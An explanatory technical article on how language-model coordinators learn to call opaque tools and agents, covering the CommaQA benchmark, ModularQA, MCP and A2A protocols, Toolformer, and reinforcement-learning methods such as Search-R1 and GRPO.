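# Learning to use opaque tools and agents through natural language

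## The problem of using an agent one cannot look inside

A language model continues the text it is given, and on its own it can draw only on what training left in its weights. It can do more by sending text to other systems and using their replies. An agent is any system that takes text and returns text when called, such as a calculator, a search engine or another company's language model. A simple agent is also called a tool. An agent is opaque when the caller can neither inspect nor change its weights, code, data or reasoning, and has only its description, replies and price to judge it by. The coordinator is the language model that splits up a task, calls agents and combines their replies. It has to learn which agent to call, when, and in what words, without seeing inside the agents.

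Khot, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Hey AI, Can You Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents?*, give a small example: "What movies has the director of Kill Bill appeared in?" Suppose two agents are available. A text agent answers questions from a large collection of prose, and a table agent looks things up in tables such as filmographies. The coordinator can then solve the task with two calls, which look like this in a slightly simplified version of the paper's notation:

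```
#1 = [textqa]  "Who directed Kill Bill?"
#2 = [tableqa] "Which movies has #1 appeared in?"
```

The word in brackets names the agent, and #1 stands for the reply to the first call, here "Quentin Tarantino". A decomposition is a sequence of calls, each addressed to a named agent, that together solve a task.

Even two calls leave room for mistakes. The coordinator has to send each question to the agent that holds the answer, and it cannot complete the second call until the first reply arrives. If the film had two directors, the first reply would be a list, and the table agent cannot handle a question that contains a list. The coordinator would have to ask about each name separately and merge the results. Wording is another difficulty. The paper's sample question for the table agent, "List the movies directed by Quentin Tarantino", is about films he directed, while the task is about films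 he appeared in. A coordinator with only that sample would have to guess, or find out by trying, whether the agent also takes questions about acting.

### The formal problem

Khot and colleagues state the learning problem in general terms. There is a complex task T, and the learner receives three things:

- agents f₁, …, fₘ, each a function from text to text, whose abilities in combination suffice for T;
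- for each agent fᵢ, some examples from Lᵢ, the space of inputs that the agent accepts;
- a training set D of N pairs (xₖ, yₖ), where xₖ is an instance of the task and yₖ its final answer.

They chose these as the minimum that makes the task learnable, and it is worth seeing what goes wrong without each.

If the agents cannot solve the task between them, there is nothing for a coordinator to learn. ModularQA, an earlier system that passed sub-questions to existing question-answering models, made 65% of its errors on the HotpotQA question set because it needed answers that none of its agents could give. Such failures are weak evidence of how well a coordinator splits up questions.

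The examples from Lᵢ show both the form a request must take and what the agent is for. "Buy the book 'Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone'" is a valid input for Amazon's assistant Alexa, and it is evidence that Alexa can buy books. Khot and colleagues prefer such sentences to a formal specification of abilities because these agents already take natural language. But Lᵢ may be very large, and the coordinator sees only a few examples from it, so it has to infer which other inputs are valid.

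Without D, there would be no way to tell whether one decomposition is better than another. Khot and colleagues expect D to be small, partly because annotations for complex tasks are hard to collect. A small D also means that a model has to use the agents, because it has too few examples to learn the task from scratch. The tasks must also require combining agents. On older datasets of questions meant to need several steps, models trained only on final answers often needed to ask just one simple question, so they never learned to combine agents.

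Everything else about the agents is hidden from the coordinator. It has no access to their weights, so it cannot obtain their gradients, the derivatives that training normally uses to trace an error back through a network. Training can correct the coordinator's own weights after a wrong final answer, but the error signal cannot pass through the agent to show how a different question would have changed the reply. The coordinator also lacks the agents' knowledge bases, their training data, and the particular facts that each task depends on. Khot and colleagues gave some of this information to comparison models as an intermediate step for research, but they stress that the user of a proprietary agent may get none of it. The user also cannot simply build one model with all the agents' skills, because the agents may rely on private data and may have been expensive to train even once.

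The most important missing information is the correct decomposition of each training task. When annotators supply decompositions, the coordinator learns by imitation, predicting each annotated call from the calls and replies before it. End-task supervision gives only the task and its final answer, so the coordinator must find a working sequence of calls by itself. With ten candidate questions at every step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three calls and ten million of seven, and trying them out requires many calls to the agents. A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the sequence was sound, because on yes-or-no tasks a senseless chain of questions will produce the right answer about half the time. Working out which decisions caused the final success or failure is called credit assignment, and it is much harder when part of the process happens inside systems that the learner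 cannot see. On Khot and colleagues' benchmark, the same kind of coordinator answered every question correctly after training on correct decompositions, but under 6% when it had to find them through a limited search.

### The calling loop

Calling a tool is simple and works in much the same way whether the tool is a calculator or a rival company's model. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a name n, documentation d, an optional set of parameters p, and an executable function e. A call goes through the following steps.

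1. The software around the model places the name, documentation and parameters of every available tool in the model's context, next to the user's request q.
2. The model generates text. Where a tool is useful, part of this text is a call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it.
3. The surrounding software picks out the call and runs e on the arguments. This happens outside the model, often on someone else's computer.
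4. The software appends the result r to the context.
5. The model resumes generating, now with the call and the result as part of the text it continues. It may produce another call or a final answer.

In symbols, the model draws its first stretch of text s from the distribution

P(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (nₙ, dₙ, pₙ)).

The executable e does not appear in this expression, so the coordinator cannot tell apart two agents with the same name, documentation and parameters until their replies differ. The Kill Bill task takes two rounds of the loop. The full record of such an attempt, including the coordinator's text, its calls and the agents' replies, is called a trajectory.

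The coordinator's weights stay fixed while the loop runs, so any information the coordinator has about an agent must come from earlier training or from the context, which includes the agent's description and earlier replies. Each new reply is treated like any other text in the context, and nothing in steps 4 and 5 checks whether it is true.

### Two sources of opacity

Hallinan and colleagues trace opacity to two causes. One, documentation opacity, affects tools that behave regularly and could be described, but whose descriptions are wrong or missing. Their examples are old company systems that depend on knowledge nobody wrote down, and public tool collections whose descriptions vary widely in quality. Better documentation could remove this kind of opacity.

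Intrinsic opacity is harder to deal with, because the tool is too complex for even its maker to describe in full. A search engine is the standard example. It takes only a single string of text, but its results depend on which documents it indexes and in what units, which periods and topics they cover, whether it matches keywords, and whether it runs further searches of its own or has a language model direct them. The maker can document some of this, but cannot predict how a neural ranking system will treat every unusual query. The coordinator has to learn the rest by using the tool and examining the results.

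In one of their examples, an agent must choose between two question-answering tools to find out how long a person with flu stays contagious. One tool answers five to seven days after symptoms appear and cites Reddit and an advocacy group. The other cites an epidemiology journal and adds that contagion starts about a day before the symptoms, which matters to anyone deciding whether to visit a relative. A line about sources in each tool's description would help considerably in distinguishing them. It would not show how either tool handles a badly phrased medical question, so a single agent can easily be opaque for both reasons at once.

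### How current interfaces build opacity in

In function calling, a developer gives a model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and its parameters, and the model writes structured calls to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises the connection between the model's software and the tools. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues explain in *A2ABREAK* (2026) that without a shared protocol, N models and M tools need a separate connector for every pairing, or N × M in all, whereas a shared protocol needs only N + M. For ten models and a hundred tools, that is 110 pieces of software instead of 1,000. The MCP project released the current specification on 28 July 2026 and reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

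Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example. The client, the software that runs the model, first requests a list of tools. The server returns one named get_weather, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and an input schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Here the only input is a required string, a city name or zip code. The model selects the tool and supplies "New York". The client forwards the call, and the server replies with a short text giving a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and a flag showing that no error occurred.

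This is enough for a well-formed call, but it leaves out where the readings come from, how old they are, and which Springfield the service would choose if a user typed only "Springfield". The Model Context Protocol requires a tool definition to include an input schema but not a description. The definition has no separate field for example inputs, though a developer can put some in the description. A server may also publish an output schema, but this constrains only the form of a reply. If a travel tool receives a departure date in the past, it can return a message that explains the problem, and the coordinator can correct the call. But a wrong temperature in the right format triggers no error message. A reply that is wrong or unusable but carries no error signal is called a silent failure.

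Since the July 2026 version, MCP no longer keeps a session between calls. A server that has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, stores the contents itself and returns an identifier that the model must repeat in later calls. MCP's developers found that this works better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool.

MCP does not include a tool's internal workings in the exchange. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 for delegating work between independent agents, makes this an explicit principle. Under the heading "Opaque Execution", the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides for agents to collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives data privacy and intellectual property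 as the reasons. Some of this opacity is therefore deliberate, because owners could describe more of their agents than they wish to. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026 and moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (*A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

An agent card describes an A2A agent in a structured file, which the agent's owner normally publishes at a fixed address on the agent's web domain. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, lists the card's contents: who provides the agent, where and how to reach it, how to authenticate, and a list of skills, each with a description, tags and example inputs. After reading the card, the client sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, which then passes through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed" and may produce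 a result. The client cannot see which model or tools did the work, and if the remote agent calls other services, A2A does not describe those calls.

Lotfi and colleagues distinguish sharply between MCP tools, which they describe as subordinate and fully controlled by the caller, and A2A agents, which they describe as autonomous peers. Their description of MCP tools fits a small program on the user's own machine better than a server run by another company, whose code is as inaccessible to the user as an A2A agent's. The Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes the protocols by the type of interaction rather than the code behind it, and notes that a simple A2A skill could appear as an MCP tool. A coordinator that has to learn what to send faces much the same problem with another company's MCP server as with an A2A agent.

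In terms of the formal problem, the protocols supply the agents f₁ to fₘ and part of what the coordinator needs to know about each Lᵢ. The example inputs on an agent card come closest to what Khot and colleagues had in mind, but the agent's owner writes them, and they may not be accurate. Ghumare regards them as closer to product copy than to documentation, since other agents read them when choosing where to send work. They can also be uninformative. The only example input on one of the sample cards he reproduces is "hi". Neither protocol supplies anything like D, the tasks with known answers, so whoever wants the coordinator to learn has to provide them.

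## The CommaQA experiments

Before posing the general problem, several of the same researchers had built a system that learned to question existing models without annotated decompositions. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) calls the system's coordinator a next-question generator. It reads the complex question and all calls and replies so far, then writes the next call, which consists of an agent's name and a question for that agent. When it writes an end marker instead, the last reply becomes the answer.

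### Learning the language of existing models

Training such a generator requires examples of good sub-questions, but nobody had written any. The researchers first modelled what kinds of question each agent could handle, then produced the examples from final answers.

ModularQA, the system they built this way, has two agents. One is a neural network trained on SQuAD, a large collection of factual questions about short paragraphs. The other is a small calculator program that subtracts numbers or dates, compares them and turns a percentage into its complement. To capture the language of the SQuAD agent, the team trained another model on the same data in reverse. Given a paragraph, an answer and a few words to use, it writes a question with that answer.

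One example comes from DROP, a dataset of questions that need arithmetic. The question is how many years the services sector took to rebound, and the correct answer is 1. According to the paragraph, the sector shrank in 2002 and rebounded in 2003. A program searches the paragraph for pairs of numbers that differ by 1 and finds these two years. The reversed model then writes a question for each year: "In what year did the services sector rebound?" and "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" The last call is diff(2003, 2002), which goes to the calculator. The system sends each question to its agent and keeps only those that get the expected answer. The phrase "start to take a dip" is not in the original question, so a method that only cut the question into pieces could not have produced it.

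This procedure found a chain of calls leading to the right answer for about half of the questions. The next-question generator, trained on those chains, then produced decompositions for all the questions, and 81% led to the right answer. On DROP, ModularQA reached an F1 score of 87.9 out of 100, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. NumNet+V2, a specialised model without agents, scored 91.6. With only a fifth of the training questions, ModularQA scored slightly higher, at 87.0 against 85.4.

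Much of ModularQA's score on DROP depended on search. The system samples several candidate questions at each step, follows the resulting chains and chooses among them with a scoring model. When it took only the most likely question at each step, its score fell from 87.9 to 60.2. Khot and colleagues explain that the agent often cannot answer the most likely question, while a different question would have worked.

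The method also depended on rules that the researchers wrote for five classes of question, such as differences and comparisons. The DROP results cover only questions within the system's scope, which make up 18.7% of the training set. The reversed model also needed SQuAD, the agent's own training data, which would be unavailable if the agent were opaque.

### Why existing datasets were a poor test

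HotpotQA, the other dataset in these experiments, contains questions meant to require facts from two documents. ModularQA scored 61.8 on it. DecompRC, a system designed for HotpotQA and trained on human decompositions, scored 70.3, but it could choose to answer a question in one step. It did so on 79 of 253 sampled questions within ModularQA's scope where ModularQA produced a chain, so a higher score on HotpotQA is poor evidence of skill in combining agents.

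The other problem was ModularQA's agents. The 65% of its HotpotQA errors mentioned earlier came from intermediate questions with several answers or a yes-or-no answer. The SQuAD agent returns a single piece of text, so it could not have returned a list, however the question was worded.

### How CommaQA is built

Khot and colleagues built CommaQA, short for "communicating with agents for question answering", to avoid both problems. It is synthetic; a generator creates a small world of entities and relations, such as who directed which film, and writes questions about it. The entities have invented names like Gigafuna and Clenestration, so a model cannot use anything it learned about real films. Each world is randomly generated and used for only one group of questions, so memorising facts from the training worlds does not help in the test worlds.

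The agents are Python functions that match a question against fixed templates and look up the answer in the world's facts. Their answers are always correct, but they can answer only questions whose wording matches a template. The designers chose functions over language models because a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar wording is hard to predict and running one for every call would take a lot of computation. Most relations have templates in both directions ("Who directed…?" and "For which movies was… a director?") and in several phrasings.

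Some facts could plausibly appear in either text or a table. The generator gives each such relation to one agent per world, and the agent may differ between worlds. For example, film awards may be in the text agent's collection for one question and in the table agent's for another. The question does not reveal which agent has them, so the coordinator has to find out by trying the agents.

CommaQA consists of three datasets of 10,000 questions each, with 80% for training.

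| | Explicit | Implicit | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | films | things people made or used | sports |
| Agents | text, table | text, knowledge base, maths | text, table, maths |
| Average steps per question type | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Question templates for the agents | 42 | 68 | 30 |
| Average facts per world | 169 | 176 | 80 |

In the explicit set, the question itself describes the steps. Answering "What awards have movies written by people born in 1905 won?" requires finding the people, then their films, then the awards. Implicit questions don't specify the steps. Depending on the world, answering "What objects has Kapod helped to make?" could require finding companies that Kapod founded and the materials they produce, companies and their devices, or technologies that Kapod developed himself. Numeric questions add comparisons and have the longest chains of steps.

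Besides lists, the agents can return maps, which pair each item with its own values. Neither fits directly into a question, so every call also specifies an operator that determines how to handle the earlier reply. Combining five basic operators with simple clean-up steps, such as removing duplicates, gives about 20 operators.

### One numeric question, step by step

The question "Who threw discuses shorter than 51.8?" takes four steps. This is the correct decomposition, with the agents' replies shortened:

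| Step | Question | Agent | Operator | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Who threw discus? | text | select | Lobsteroid, Karfman, Terbaryan, … |
| #2 | What were the lengths of the discus throws by #1? | text | project | Lobsteroid: 65.6 and 46.0; Karfman: … |
| #3 | What is the smallest value among #2? | maths | projectValues | Lobsteroid: 46.0; Karfman: 51.8; … |
| #4 | Is #3 less in value than 51.8? | maths | filterValues_keys | Lobsteroid, … |

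The select operator makes a single call. With project, the software sends the same question once for each athlete and records which throws belong to which athlete. In step 3, projectValues passes each athlete's distances to the maths agent and keeps the name attached to the result. The last operator sends a yes-or-no question about each distance, keeps the entries where the answer is yes, and returns only the names. Karfman is excluded because his shortest throw is exactly 51.8.

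With ten athletes, this four-step chain makes 31 calls, one in step 1 and ten in each of the other steps. A mistake in the operator is as damaging as one in the question. If step 2 pooled all the throws into one list, step 3 would find the shortest throw of the whole competition without recording who threw it.

### What the models scored

In the main experiment, the coordinator had only questions and final answers to learn from. A program tried chains of calls on the training questions and saved every chain that ended in exactly the right answer. Khot and colleagues then trained a ModularQA-style next-question generator on the saved chains. For comparison, they trained the same kind of generator on the correct ("gold") decompositions, and they also trained ordinary models that read the agents' facts directly without calling any agents. The scores are percentages of questions with every item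 of the answer correct.

| Training and information | Explicit | Implicit | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, 5 candidates per step | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Final answers only, 10 candidates per step | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No agents, all facts of the world | 0.9–1.0 | 10.2 | 35.4–39.0 |
| No agents, facts chosen by a trained selector | 40.1–42.3 | 49.4–49.9 | 43.4–44.7 |
| Gold decompositions, likeliest question each time | 75.4 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
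| Gold decompositions with search | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The models without agents received every fact in the world as text, and in the stronger version a separate network had learned from annotations which facts mattered. They still scored below 50%, partly because the scoring was strict and answers in the explicit set contain about three items on average. The best of these models had an F1 score of about 76 on that set, so many of its answers were partly right. The models were also small by current standards. The largest in the comparison had three billion parameters, and a version with 11 billion did no better.

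Gold decompositions with search gave a perfect score, which shows that the agents can solve every question and that the generator can learn to direct them. The gap between the last two rows reflects the design of the worlds. When either agent could have the awards, or any of three routes could lead to an object, the most likely first question is often a dead end, and a search can try an alternative. Search made no difference on the numeric set, where questions do not have several decompositions.

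Another test used familiar calls in new combinations. The training questions asked, for example, about awards to the actors in prize-winning films and about films by directors from a given country, while a test question asked about awards to the directors of prize-winning films. With gold decompositions and search, the coordinator scored 79.4% on these explicit questions and 97.6% on the numeric ones. The best model without agents scored 39.2% and 23.8%. On the explicit set, the coordinator often had the right plan but worded a question in a way that matched none of the agents' templates, such as "Who are the directors in the movie…?" A language model acting as the agent would probably have understood that question, so some of the lost 20 points are due to the strictness of the Python functions, though a rigid company database would be just as strict.

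### The size of the search

The zeros for final answers alone are easier to understand with an estimate of how many chains there are. In the numeric set, 30 question templates and about 20 operators give 600 possible calls at each step. Over five steps, close to the average for that set, this makes 600⁵, or about 8 × 10¹³ chains. Many of them are invalid, for instance because they apply a list operator to a single number. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the choice of which earlier reply goes into each question, which would raise it. The same calculation for all three sets, using the longest chain that the search allowed, gives:

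| | Possible calls per step | Longest chain | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 42 × 20 = 840 | 3 | about 6 × 10⁸ |
| Implicit | 68 × 20 = 1,360 | 4 | about 3 × 10¹² |
| Numeric | 30 × 20 = 600 | 7 | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |

Khot and colleagues reduced these numbers by restricting the search. It used only the ten or so operators that CommaQA needs, and always began with select. It replaced the names in the agents' sample questions with blanks, and after the first step it filled these only with earlier replies. It then ranked the questions by how many words they shared with the complex question, and combined the highest-ranked ones with randomly chosen operators to make 5, 10, 15 or 20 candidates per step. With 20 candidates, the upper limit is 8,000 chains for an explicit question, 160,000 for an implicit one and 1.28 billion for a numeric one. The real figures are far lower because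 the search discarded any candidate that the agent could not answer.

On the explicit set, widening the search was enough:

| Candidates per step | Agent calls | Questions with a successful chain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70,801 | 242 | 0 |
| 10 | 116,595 | 421 | 17.0 |
| 15 | 541,816 | 870 | 32.8 |
| 20 | 683,168 | 1,669 | 98.9 |

The scores rise in jumps, from about one sixth of the questions to about one third, then to nearly all of them. Each set contains six types of question in equal numbers, so the coordinator plausibly learned one type, then two, then all six. If so, whether the search finds examples of every type matters more than how many it finds in total.

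The search made about 410 calls for every question it solved. The cost is negligible when the calls are to Python functions, but at an assumed cent per call to a commercial model, the total would be nearly $7,000 for one narrow family of film questions.

A wider search did not help on the other two sets. On the implicit set, 1.5 million calls produced no successful chains. On the numeric set, doubling the candidates from 5 to 10 raised the number of calls from 94,000 to 351,000 and yielded six more chains, but the chains still covered the same 27 questions. Khot and colleagues report no gain on either set with as many as 2 million calls.

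The ranking by shared words is a likelier cause of this than size alone, because the implicit set has far fewer possible chains than the numeric set and still produced none. "What movies has #1 written?" shares two content words with the film question it helps to answer. "Which companies has Kapod founded?" shares only a name with "What objects has Kapod helped to make?" The ranking discards names and has no way to detect that founding a company is one way of helping to make its products. Khot and colleagues attribute the success on the explicit set to its short chains and verbal clues.

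The zeros therefore mainly reflect the search procedure. No language model helped propose the chains, and a model with ordinary world knowledge might well think of companies when asked what someone helped to make. The researchers conclude that the two harder sets need smarter search strategies. Reinforcement learning, in which a coordinator learns from its own successful attempts, is an obvious candidate.

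### Decomposed Prompting

Large language models soon made it possible to build a coordinator without training one. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with a few worked decompositions and had it continue the pattern for a new question. A controller program sends each sub-question to a handler and adds the reply to GPT-3's context. The handler may be GPT-3 with its own prompt, a further decomposition, or a conventional program such as a search index. Because the parts communicate only through text, a developer can replace one handler without changing the rest.

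Separate prompts help most clearly on simple tasks. GPT-3 had trouble picking out, say, the third letter of a word, so the researchers gave this job to a handler that lists the letters with their positions and then looks up the right one. When the task was to join such letters from several words, accuracy stayed near 100% as the number of words grew. A single prompt that spelled out the same steps was less accurate, and its accuracy fell further with longer inputs.

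The researchers used only CommaQA's explicit set, shortened to fit GPT-3's context of about 2,000 tokens, and changed the task to reading comprehension. The prompt contains the facts of the world, and GPT-3 uses them to answer the sub-questions. Decomposed Prompting was more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning in a single pass, on both ordinary questions and new combinations. Splitting the sub-questions among three specialised handlers helped slightly more than using one handler for all of them.

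Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, give figures for the same comparison with later models. Their own method places descriptions of the basic skills and examples of how to combine them in one prompt, and does without separate handlers. With ChatGPT, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

| Method | Ordinary questions | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 55.0 | 46.4 |
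| Decomposed Prompting | 64.0 | 73.5 |
| Skills-in-Context | 70.0 | 80.8 |

The higher scores on new combinations are surprising, but Khot and colleagues had seen a small rise of the same kind, which they traced to facts that were easier for their handlers to read off. Chen and colleagues' lead over Decomposed Prompting suggests that passing text between separate prompts itself lowers scores. They argue that a single pass gives errors less opportunity to spread from one stage to the next. A single pass isn't possible when the knowledge belongs to someone else's agent and cannot go into the prompt.

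None of these results is direct evidence about learning from final answers. People wrote the example decompositions, and the "agents" were the same language model reading facts that were visible to it. Both papers also left out the implicit and numeric sets, so they do not show whether a stronger coordinator learning only from final answers would still score zero on them.

### What error-free agents leave untested

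The errors in Decomposed Prompting came mostly from the handlers. In one case the coordinator sent a handler a question about which films a writer called Haldron had written, and the handler returned only two of the three titles. Nothing in the reply indicated an error, the remaining steps ran normally, and the final answer omitted one of two awards. CommaQA's original agents never produce silent failures like this. ModularQA's agents were fallible too. Of 30 wrong answers on DROP that the researchers examined, ten came from agent errors and 16 from bad decompositions.

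Errors of this kind would affect training as well as final scores, because the search saves a chain only if it ends in exactly the right answer. In the discus example with ten athletes, suppose each of the 31 calls independently had a 95% chance of a correct reply. All 31 would be correct only about one time in five. Some errors would be harmless, such as a wrong distance that is still above 51.8, but the search would often discard a correct decomposition because of a wrong reply. It could also save a wrong decomposition that reached the answer by luck. The ModularQA team had to accept some of this noise. When training their scoring model, they counted a chain as good if its answer had an F1 score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

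CommaQA's agents also make the search easier by giving no answer to questions they cannot handle. Each failed call rules out a whole branch of possible chains. A language model asked about something outside its knowledge may instead give a plausible reply, and the search would keep that branch. Only one agent in each CommaQA world holds a given relation, so the coordinator can also infer from a failed call that another agent has the fact, and it never has to deal with two agents that disagree.

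The experiments also simplify the task of learning each agent's input language. *CommaQA Dataset* (Khot, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) includes a file that lists valid questions for each agent, and the search builds its calls from such questions. It does not have to discover wordings or abilities that the examples leave out, which is a large part of learning to use a real opaque agent.

Khot and colleagues suggest extending CommaQA to address several of these gaps by using more varied language, including imperfect agents that attempt questions outside their scope, and testing generalisation to agents not used in the coordinator's training. They also suggest adding yes-or-no tasks.

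## How final answers can teach a model to call agents

Search and imitation, the method that trained CommaQA's coordinator, needs no access to the agents' weights. A program only has to compare the last reply in each chain with the known answer and save the chains that match, though some will have matched by luck.

### Right answers from wrong chains

Suppose a training question asks what movies the director of an invented film, *Red Harbour*, has appeared in. The director has made two films, played a small part in each, and acted in nothing else. A search could find two successful chains:

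```
A:  #1 = [textqa]  "Who directed Red Harbour?"
    #2 = [tableqa] "Which movies has #1 appeared in?"

B:  #1 = [textqa]  "Who directed Red Harbour?"
    #2 = [tableqa] "Which movies has #1 directed?"
```

Both chains return the same two titles, so the program saves both. Chain B is spurious. It reaches the right answer for the wrong reason and will fail for any director who acts in other people's films. A coordinator might even choose B over the other chain if the table agent's sample questions are about directing.

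Researchers met this problem earlier in semantic parsing, which translates questions into formal queries that a computer can run on a database. When they trained parsers on questions and answers alone, the search for queries turned up many that gave the right answer by coincidence. If the answer is 4, for example, a query that adds 2 and 2 matches it as well as one that multiplies them.

Suppose a search tries 1,000 chains for a task, only one is sound, and each of the others has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by luck. The search will then save about ten spurious chains along with the sound one, or about 500 if the question is yes-or-no. Lucky hits are much rarer when the answer is a list of three names.

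Training on many tasks corrects some of this. A particular wrong pattern may work on one task in a hundred, so the sound pattern, which works on every task, is the most frequent one in the training data. This correction fails if the coincidence is systematic. If nearly all directors in the training set act in their own films and no others, chain B succeeds almost as often as chain A, and the final answers contain little evidence against it. ModularQA reduced the problem by also checking intermediate replies, but those checks relied on its hand-written rules.

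### Learning from the text that follows a call

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a training signal that needs no tasks. It inserts calls into ordinary web pages and keeps those whose replies make the next words easier to predict, so the words already on the page serve as the known answer.

Their coordinator was GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, and it had five tools. For each tool, the researchers wrote a short instruction with demonstrations. They wrote two demonstrations for a question-answering model, three each for a Wikipedia search engine and a translation model, and five each for a calculator and a calendar.

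1. GPT-J reads the demonstrations and a web text. By default, the software picks up to five positions where the model gives at least a 5% probability to starting a call, and samples up to five calls at each.
2. The software runs every call and records the reply.
3. It measures how well GPT-J predicts the following text with and without the reply, and discards calls that do not help enough.
4. GPT-J trains on the web texts with the remaining calls and replies inserted.

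The measure in step 3 is a loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual text. For a call at position i it is

L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), with j running from i to the end of the text.

Here xⱼ is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and z is any extra text placed in front. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to zero after the fifth, so only the next five tokens count. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its reply. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and the other with the call but no reply. The software keeps the call if

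L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where the margin τ is 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. A margin of 1.0 means that the reply multiplies the typical probability of the next few tokens by at least e, or about 2.7. The comparison with an unanswered call is necessary because a question can give away what comes next even if the reply is useless.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, the question-answering model returned "6,853 km" just before the text gave the same figure, and the call scored 2.08. The filter is less reliable near the cutoff. For the headline "Catch this fast train to success!", the search engine returned an irrelevant passage about a song in the Canadian charts of 1971, yet the call scored 0.92, higher than two calls that Schick and colleagues judged useful. The filter also measures agreement with the page rather than truth, so an agent that repeats a web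 page's outdated figure would pass.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model answered 40.4% correctly, compared with 14.8% when its calls were switched off. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. The gain was smaller on general questions with Wikipedia search. On one such set, the model's score rose from 18.9% to 26.3%, but GPT-3 scored 29.0% without any tools. Schick and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simple search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query that had returned poor results.

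Toolformer also cannot learn chains of calls. It samples each call independently, so its training texts never contain a call that uses an earlier reply. Even if they did, the filter would probably reject many first steps. For example, answering CommaQA's question about what Kapod has helped to make requires the names of his companies, but those names do not make the product names easier to predict until another call looks up the products. The method can also be wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

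### Why the agents drop out of the gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a coordinator on its own attempts, both failures and successes. It can handle chains of any length because it needs only a reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A short derivation shows why it works even though the error signal cannot pass through an opaque agent.

Let q be the task, cₜ the text that the coordinator writes at step t, and oₜ the agent's reply to it. The last text, c_T, contains the final answer. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of coordinator terms and agent terms:

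p(trajectory | q) = π(c₁ | q) · A(o₁ | c₁) · π(c₂ | q, c₁, o₁) · A(o₂ | c₁, o₁, c₂) · … · π(c_T | q, c₁, …, o_T₋₁)

The function π is the probability that the coordinator assigns to its own text, and it depends on the coordinator's weights θ. A is the probability that the agent gives a particular reply. Nobody outside the agent's company can calculate A, because it depends on all the agent's hidden weights, code and data.

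Training tries to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum over all possible trajectories of p · R, where R is the trajectory's reward. The gradient ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to θ. Because ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient of J is the expected value of R · ∇log p. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p = Σₜ log π(cₜ | …) + Σₜ log A(oₜ | …)

The coordinator's weights do not appear anywhere in A. Changing them may change which question the agent receives, but not how likely it is to give a certain reply to a certain question. The derivative of the second sum is therefore zero, which leaves

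∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇log π(cₜ | q, c₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) ].

The coordinator's owner has access to everything in this expression. The training software runs some attempts, records the rewards, and raises the probability of the text the coordinator wrote in attempts that did well. The agents still affect the result, because their replies determine which trajectories occur and which succeed.

Because the agent is opaque, the coordinator has to find better questions by trial and error. It also adapts to the agent as it was during training, so if the provider later replaces the model behind the service, some of what the coordinator learned may no longer be true.

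### Leaving the replies out of the loss

Software for training language models normally computes the loss over a whole text, and in a trajectory the agents write part of that text. The coordinator can assign a probability to an agent's reply, as it can to any text, but the gradient above has no terms for these replies. If the software included such terms, each success would train the coordinator to write the agents' replies itself, and each failure would train it to avoid writing them.

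*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prevented this with a mask that gives weight 1 to tokens the coordinator wrote and 0 to tokens from the search engine. Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered an average of 43.1% correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it. The three-billion-parameter version averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it.

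### Scoring attempts against one another

A reward of 1 means little without knowing how hard the task is. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains an additional network to predict the reward and credits an attempt for doing better than predicted. This network is typically about as large as the coordinator. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and scores each against the group. The score, or advantage, of attempt i is

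Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the coordinator's text in the first and last attempts more likely and its text in the other two less likely. To avoid large jumps, GRPO limits how much changing any token's probability in one update can improve the training objective. Search-R1 set the limit at 20%. GRPO usually also penalises the coordinator for moving too far from the original model.

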